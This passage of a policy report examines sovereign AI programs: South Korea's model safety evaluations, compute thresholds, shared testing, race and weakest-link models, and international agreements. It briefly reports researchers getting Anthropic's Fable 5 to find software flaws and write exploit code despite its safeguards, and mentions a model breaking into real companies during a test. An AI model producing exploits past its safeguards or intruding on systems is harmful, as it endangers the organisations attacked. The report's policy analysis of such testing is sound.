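Kanana Essence 1.5, from the South Korean internet company Kakao, was the only named model with a published result. The ministry announced in December 2025 that the model had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). This was an easy standard to beat, since both foreign models dated from 2024 and Mistral's models have done badly in other safety tests.

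Kakao may also have helped write the test used on its own model, Kanana. The institute ran the test with TTA, a Korean testing and standards body. TTA and Kakao had both helped build AssurAI, a set of questions for finding risks in Korean-language models (Lim, Han and colleagues, *AssurAI*, 2025). It is unclear whether the Kanana test used these questions. If it did, Kakao's involvement could have made the result look better than it should, even if no one cheated.

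The ministry told Money Today that publishing any evaluation of a commercial model was rare, and that Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and the EU had never done it. That may be true of those six, but the British and American institutes have published much more informative results, including how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack.

By November the Korean institute was doing more. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it had carried out safety evaluations for the national model contest and joined checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). A check before use protects the organization that plans to use the model, but it doesn't protect everyone else if the developer has already published the weights.

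Kim Myung-joo still wants the institute to have a right of access. He said companies don't invite it in just because it wants to test something, and he hopes to gain access through both diplomacy and rule changes. He also stressed that the institute provides evidence and doesn't approve or stop releases. The company and the government decide what to do.

### Whether a state can judge its own champion

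The Korean institute is part of ETRI, a state research body that itself develops AI. ETRI does this with money from the science ministry, and its work includes six vision-language models and a benchmark for testing the safety of such models. The ministry, which oversees ETRI, also funds the national model contest and decides which teams stay in it.

Officials are more likely to withhold a bad result than to change it to protect a Korean team, and nobody has shown that they have changed one. According to Lee Na-yeon, people in the industry think the institute was reluctant to publish partly because its results would reveal the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the contest. Kim Myung-joo now plans to publish as much as possible unless the company objects, but a company whose model did badly has the most reason to object.

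Reducing the number of developers could make this conflict worse. While the ministry is funding several teams, it can drop one without abandoning the project. But in the planned frontier program, the government intends to own a share of the business. If an evaluator found a serious danger just before release, the government would lose money by delaying, and it might have no other national model to promote.

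Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the law to give the institute legal independence and control over its budget and hiring. That would make it harder for the ministry to punish unwelcome findings and might make recruitment easier. Some political pressure would remain, since parliament also has an interest in the national champion.

A foreign institute could test the national champion's models instead, or repeat some of the tests, much as WHO inspectors visit vaccine factories alongside the national regulator. Korea and Singapore already work together and could begin by testing each other's models. The British institute can more easily be impartial about frontier models because most of those it tests belong to American companies, but it depends on those companies' goodwill for early access.

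### Compute thresholds

A regulator can't test every model thoroughly, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test closely. Many rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties apply. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (calculations such as additions or multiplications). Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU's code of practice has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose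 models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk, as the Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) explains in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires additional safety measures for "high-performance" AI models. A draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure (Seungmin Helen Lee, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Separate duties apply to "high-impact" systems, a category based on what people use the AI for, but the definition is still unclear. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups, 98 percent said they weren't ready to comply. The government has suspended fines for at least a year, and the largest possible fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000).

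American rules are less settled. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In August 2026, federal officials and companies discussed a voluntary scheme that would give government testers up to 30 days with a model before its release. Money Today reports that they also discussed leaving open-weight models out of the scheme. Leaving them out would matter abroad because national programs adapt American open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

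To see where national models fall, it helps to estimate their training computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Two of these run the model on the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the total is therefore about

6 × N × D

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the larger Apertus, needs

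6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the EU's threshold and about one-sixteenth of South Korea's. Dividing the estimate by the reported 6 million chip-hours gives an average of about 290 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly 30 percent of the chip's theoretical maximum. That rate is plausible for a large training run, which supports the estimate.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's line. But the model uses only about 33 billion for each token, so the estimate falls to 2 × 10²⁴. A thousand chips running at Apertus's speed would do that much in about 73 days. A regulator that used A.X K1's total parameter count would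 overestimate its training computation by a factor of about 16.

Most national models are much smaller, so they fall well below all these thresholds, which is mostly sensible for models so far behind the frontier. The thresholds also exclude nearly every adapted model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Adapting Llama to Thai takes a tiny fraction of that, but it can still damage the model's safeguards.

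Thresholds can miss strong models too. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these had advanced the frontier. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so reaching 10²⁶ by this formula would have required about 160 trillion training tokens, more than ten times as many as Apertus used. The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computation. Even so, Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models for hacking, could be below the Korean and Californian thresholds.

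South Korea's frontier program may be the first Korean project to cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its 10,000 chips would reach it in about 116 days if each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The Act's extra safety duties would then apply to a model that the government partly owned.

A threshold based on a model's capabilities would be better targeted, but someone has to test the model to know whether the threshold applies. Every national developer could first run a standard set of cheap hacking and biology tests, and an institute could then examine any model that scored close to the best open-weight models. The institute would also need to repeat some of the developers' tests, because a developer that wanted to avoid further scrutiny could easily run them badly.

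### Ways to cover more models

Simple tests of every national model are affordable, provided that the testers can get access and have tests in the right languages. Suppose 60 developers each release two models a year that need testing. South Korea's institute evaluated 42 models in 16 months, or about 32 a year, so four institutes of its size could evaluate all 120. Together they would cost about $27 million a year. The evaluations would be as brief as the Korean ones, and a few models would need far more work.

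Some of those tests already exist. Japan's institute has released its testing software and datasets for anyone to use, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. The Korean telecom company KT published XL-SafetyBench, a set of 5,500 test items covering ten countries, including Germany, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Seventeen experts from companies, public bodies and universities worked on it (Seo, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). A small institute can use these instead of writing every test itself.

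An institute still needs to keep some questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. It therefore has to be careful about who helps. NTT and SB Intuitions, which develop Japanese models, sit on the task force that is improving Japan's testing software, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026). They know what developers find useful, but they shouldn't see the secret questions.

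Neighboring countries could also share a testing center, which makes most sense for expensive work such as long hacking tests on a sealed network. Singapore would be an obvious host for Southeast Asia, since it has an institute, private testers and experience with the region's languages. The main difficulty is that Vietnam or Oman might not trust another country with a closed government model, so the testers may have to travel to the model.

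South Korea's institute has asked the government for a national version of this, a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks. This seems a good use of public money, given that even Anthropic accidentally connected its test systems to the internet. The facility would need much better servers than the institute's current ones, which the lawmaker's office considers inadequate for testing models with trillions of parameters.

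Countries could also accept each other's results. Kim Myung-joo wants foreign authorities to recognize Korean evaluations so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in every market. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that the institutes share results and develop common criteria. Recognition should work fairly well for hacking tests, because a model that can break into a network in Seoul can also do it in Nairobi. It works less well for refusals, which can be reliable in English and fail in Hausa. A country that accepts another's results also has to believe that the other government's testers were free to report bad news.

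Governments can use public computing power to solve the access problem. A state that lends a developer thousands of chips can require the developer to submit its model for testing before publishing it. To refuse, the developer would have to find its own chips, which most national developers can't afford. The condition would cover small models that compute thresholds miss, and governments could add it to the loan agreement without a new law. It would not cover developers that adapt a model cheaply on rented machines.

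The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests similar uses of public money in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It wants public buyers to prefer products with published safety evaluations over equally capable ones without them. It also proposes giving open-source projects priority on public computers. This would reward openness but not testing, though adding a testing requirement would be a small change.

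South Korea could start with its own services. It plans to launch AI services built on domestic models on December 15, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The government chooses which models qualify for its AI for All program, so it could require a published safety evaluation. A company that refused would lose access to customers, as vaccine makers do if they fail WHO's checks.

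### Whether building models trains testers

Supporters of sovereign AI can reply that a country learns to test models by building them. Kim Myung-joo makes a version of this argument. He hopes South Korea can one day evaluate American and Chinese models as a third party if those two countries can't inspect each other's. He calls this an aspiration for now, and says South Korea would need both frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it.

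Some evidence supports the reply. Model developers have built several of the tests that outsiders now use, including KT's benchmarks and Kakao's contribution to AssurAI. The Apertus team documented faults in existing safety tests that would have been hard to notice without a model to try them on. Someone who has trained a model also knows how a developer might hide a weakness or miss one.

But a country doesn't need to develop its own models to test models well. Kim Myung-joo himself considers the British institute the best at evaluating frontier models, and it developed that ability without a state program to build one. Some of its senior researchers had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so experience of building models probably helped. They gained that experience at private companies, though, and Britain attracted them by setting up a well-funded institute.

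South Korea shows that a national program doesn't produce enough public testers by itself either. It has several companies that can train large models from scratch, but its institute has only six technical evaluators. The companies and the institute compete for the same people, and an engineer can usually earn more building a model than testing one for the state. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI reliability company Think for BL, told Kim Dong-won that South Korea has public programs to train people in AI, chips and security, but that none offers a proper curriculum and practical training in AI reliability.

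The shortage would be cheap to reduce if the government could find the people. Ten more evaluators at $200,000 a year each would more than double the institute's technical staff and cost $2 million a year, less than a thousandth of what the government plans to put into its frontier program.

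## What sovereign programs do to international safety agreements

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but governments need common rules to stop one another's developers from releasing it. The dilution argument predicts that sovereign AI programs will weaken those rules, because a government with its own developer could lose from strict ones. How much that matters depends on whether safety is determined by the leading developers or by the least careful one.

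### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

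A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth e × s to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

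s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster, and with ten teams the chance is 80 percent.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more safety risks, but a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With e still at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent when μ is 5.

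In the formula, doubling enmity does as much harm as doubling the number of teams. So sovereign AI programs could make a race more dangerous by making governments more hostile to one another's success, even if none of the programs' developers could win.

### Whether a distant follower is racing

Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win the race as any other team. That assumption is plainly wrong for a consortium adapting Llama to Norwegian.

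The version in which all teams know each other's capabilities is more useful here. Only Δ, the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up, matters then, so teams further behind have no effect. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risks to catch up. With e at 0.5, an advantage of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and an advantage of 0.1 gives 0.2.

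Most sovereign AI programs are therefore not part of the race that determines how careful the leading companies are. Even South Korea's frontier program, which aims to come close to the best Chinese open models, may remain too far behind to put competitive pressure on OpenAI. But developers behind the leaders can still race each other. The teams in South Korea's contest competed for chips and customers under rules that gave safety very few points, and any safety work they skipped would affect their own models.

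In the race model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. This conflicts with most proposals for cooperation, which involve sharing test results. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different problem in 1983. On an imaginary island, each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. If s₁ to sₙ are the heights of the stretches, everyone's protection is

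joint safety = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

If four citizens build to eight feet and the fifth builds to two, all five have two feet of protection. The four gain nothing by building higher, but they could gain six feet by paying the fifth to catch up.

Scott Barrett applied this idea to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox could spread again from the last country that had it, so richer countries had a selfish reason to help poorer ones vaccinate. Deflecting an asteroid is the opposite case, because one capable country could protect everybody.

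When several developers have equally dangerous models and any of them might publish the weights, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. This isn't true if that developer's model is weaker than Kimi K3, so the minimum safety standard should cover only developers whose models could do serious harm. Some dangers arise only at the frontier, such as a new model breaking into real companies during a test, and these depend mostly on how the leading developers behave.

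The incentives also differ. The last country with smallpox benefits from eliminating it, but if every other AI developer holds back a dangerous model, the remaining one may win customers by releasing its own. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to catch and punish cheats, whereas Hirshleifer's islanders mostly need to know that their neighbors will build their dikes.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

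Four AI summits provide the clearest record of what governments have been willing to say together. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. Companies there promised to publish safety frameworks, though some never did. The Seoul texts also listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

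The Paris summit of February 2025 was largely about investment. Frazier reports that French officials put substantial resources into promoting Mistral and attracting capital, while Macron courted investors by pledging to "simplify" EU rules. The final statement dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

AI sovereignty and a possible coalition of middle powers were "front and center" at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Companies there, including Indian developers, made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Better tests in Hindi would be useful, but these promises are much weaker than the Seoul commitment to set conditions for halting a release.

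National champions explain part of the shift away from safety at international AI summits. France used the Paris summit to promote its own champion, Mistral. But Mistral already existed when France signed the Bletchley declaration. The United States made the sharpest break, though it has leading companies and doesn't need a sovereign program. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

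Britain had no champion comparable to Mistral, yet it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites the institute as an example of a wider move from "safety" towards "security", in which governments treat AI models as military assets and fewer people make the decisions. The summits also came to include more countries worried about being left out of AI altogether. Because so many things changed at once, the summit texts are poor evidence that sovereign AI programs weakened safety rules.

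### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The negotiations over the EU's AI Act are a clearer case. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add some, and by autumn 2023 negotiators were moving towards a tiered system with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

France, Germany and Italy objected that November. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. Like Mistral, they wanted the law to regulate what people used AI for instead of the models themselves.

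Mistral had close ties to the French government. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was a shareholder and adviser, and he warned that the Act could kill Mistral. Germany had its own national champion, Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a funding round worth about $500 million.

The deal reached in December 2023 included binding duties for general-purpose models despite the three governments' objections, with stricter duties generally applying above a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, was far below that threshold. By the usual formula, it would have had to train on roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach it. Open-source models below the threshold were also exempt from some of the paperwork. Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced, but France joined the other member states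 in approving the text in February 2024.

Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a commercial model whose weights it did not release. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the company described as Europe's independent, open alternative.

This is good evidence that a champion can turn its government against a strict rule, but weaker evidence that it can change the final rule, because the attempt mostly failed. Large American companies were also lobbying on the Act, and France might have worried about overregulation even without Mistral. The case also supports the point that rules can weaken without any dilution, since a few well-connected companies were enough to threaten the deal.

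Mistral's later record is mixed. In July 2025, it joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause on parts of the Act. The same month, it said it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for cyberdefense.

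Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report alarmed the US government. According to press reports summarized in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, and the episode led to a ninety-minute ultimatum.

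The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the order as probably the first export control on specific AI models rather than on the chips that run them.

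In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

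Anthropic's tests supported its claim that the danger was small. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading.

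Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models and to share information about significant ways around their safeguards.

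### A safety measure or a kill switch

European politicians mostly discussed the order as a question of dependence. *Dependence Day?*, from the French AI and Digital Council, said that the "kill switch" had become real. Jordan Bardella of the French far right urged support for Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A few people saw a safety problem, including Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who argued that Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were too weak.

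The order's wording encouraged the first reading, because it barred a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, makes the best case against the "kill switch" reading. If officials wanted to take the models offline for everyone, export control was probably the only legal tool they could use immediately, and it applies only to foreigners. Emergency economic powers require a threat largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to banning a product, and no agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. He also points out that Europe has long wanted governments to restrict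 models with inadequate safeguards.

Christakis is probably right about the motive, but foreign governments also have to plan for what Washington could do next time. According to the Stanford and Carnegie workshop, that worry dominated the foreign reaction, even though the incident had also drawn attention to dangerous capabilities. The order raised enmity, in the race model's sense.

It also damaged the case for regulation in at least one country. Nolan reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticizing Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. A badly designed safety measure thus strengthened the demand for sovereign AI, whereas in the dilution argument sovereign AI programs weaken safety rules.

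The practical damage was limited because customers had alternatives. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and still available, and that open models were only months behind. This is an argument for having several suppliers, whether or not a country wants to win a race. If hospitals and banks can switch to another model within a day, a government can withdraw a dangerous one without causing a crisis. A decent national model could be one of the alternatives.

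### Access in exchange for safety commitments

The United States could reduce demand for sovereign frontier models by guaranteeing other countries access to its own. In return, those countries would accept safety and security duties, such as protecting model weights or reporting serious incidents. Under Frazier's similar proposal for technology sharing, countries that accept more transparency and inspection would get more advanced technology, and those that keep the rules would get preferential access to chips.

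Stanford FSI gives three reasons to doubt that such a bargain would work widely. Many governments don't trust American promises. Countries without anything the United States particularly wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, have little to bargain with. And safety commitments based on catastrophic risks don't appeal much to countries more worried about jobs and development.

Events since June have done little to build trust. That month, Macron led talks at the G7 summit in Evian about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The EU negotiated with the White House for access to a private company's product, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw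 access again even after the controls ended, which Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes as part of a policy of putting American AI power first.

In November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed a narrower agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the others as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country is on the list. Several of these nine have large sovereign AI programs, so having a program doesn't stop a state from signing an agreement on security. But protecting valuable technology from theft is in a national champion's interest. A limit on what the champion may release would be a much harder test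 of a state's willingness to sign.

Importing countries can also protect themselves through how they buy AI. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, recommends government-backed contracts with several developers and data centers in different places. He thinks a country can't fully remove the risk of a cutoff, because running its whole economy on its own models and computing power would bankrupt it before a cutoff came. Instead, he suggests secure domestic computing for defense and a less capable developer among close allies. Mistral, for example, could be a shared fallback for Europe.

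### A bloc of middle powers

Middle powers could instead bargain together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the June order by proposing that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. AI Frontiers suggests that middle powers also align their tests and their monitoring of AI incidents. It points out that leading American companies depend on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers for chips.

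Common purchasing standards might do the most for safety. If a dozen governments refused to buy any model that had not been independently tested for safety, AI developers would face a demand that their customers do not make now.

Stanford FSI expects a bloc to be hard to hold together. Washington could see a separate set of chips and models as a threat and offer individual members better terms to leave. Members may also be able to use their leverage only once, because a company that has lost a supplier or a market will find others. Chatham House adds that such groups work best when their members face the same threats and can enforce discipline, which smaller groups may find easier than the EU does.

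If a bloc merges several followers into one joint developer that is still far behind, the frontier race does not change. If the joint developer gets close to the leader, the race model predicts that the leader will take more risks. The joint developer might still be more careful than its rivals. Uppsala University (2026) argues that a partnership of democracies could prioritize trustworthiness because it would face less short-term competitive pressure than private companies, but that it would not be "safety-leaning by default".

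### Leicht's case for giving up on leverage

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He thinks EU rules will fail as soon as they become a real burden, because an American company can ask its government to step in. He expects even less from UN declarations and treaties.

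He also thinks the attempt does harm, because Americans come to see safety as a foreign plan to regulate them, and governments elsewhere resent advice to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. Advocates have been reluctant to support European computing projects and frontier models, partly because these might add another competitor to the race. That reluctance has made them unpopular with governments that want both.

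Leicht would rather have safety advocates help middle powers with deployment, meaning how countries use AI and cope with its effects. This could include strengthening defenses against AI-assisted crime and cyberattacks, or preparing for the loss of jobs and income to foreign AI companies. These governments have their own reasons to want such help, so the work doesn't depend on persuading Washington.

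Leicht's criticism of treaties has held up fairly well, but he may underestimate influence that doesn't depend on pressure. The British institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Britain got that role through its expertise, even though it had no national frontier developer and no law requiring access. Leicht himself considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice a very effective way to implement the Act, although he doubts that the EU will enforce it against serious opposition.

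Deployment work also can't entirely replace limits on development. A hospital can patch its systems faster, but it has no defense against a flaw that a new model found yesterday and nobody has reported. Leicht concedes that middle powers might one day influence development again if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests.

### Whether a national model helps a state bargain for safety

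Supporters of sovereign AI can build on that concession by arguing that a state with its own model is harder to ignore. They can also argue that, in return for other countries' restraint, it can offer something that a state without a model can't, such as a promise not to publish its model's weights.

Having an alternative to foreign models strengthens a state's bargaining position. Suppose access to the best foreign model is worth $10 billion a year to a country. Without it, the country would get $4 billion of value from free open models, or $7 billion if it also had a good national model. With only the open models, it would lose $6 billion by walking away from a deal, so it might accept conditions that cost almost that much. With the national model, it would lose only $3 billion, so it could more easily refuse both unfair terms and expensive safety duties.

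The outcome then depends on what the state wants, and its national champion will have views on that. Those views can change, as DuPont's did before governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer. In the mid-1980s, European governments with large domestic producers of CFCs, the chemicals destroying the layer, resisted deep cuts. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer, had also opposed regulation. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol the following year.

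An AI developer that already tests its models thoroughly could gain from a rule that makes its rivals do so. A developer with hardly any safety staff would have to spend much more to comply, which would give its government a reason to resist the rule. So a government that funds safety work from the start of its program will find strict international rules less expensive to support later.
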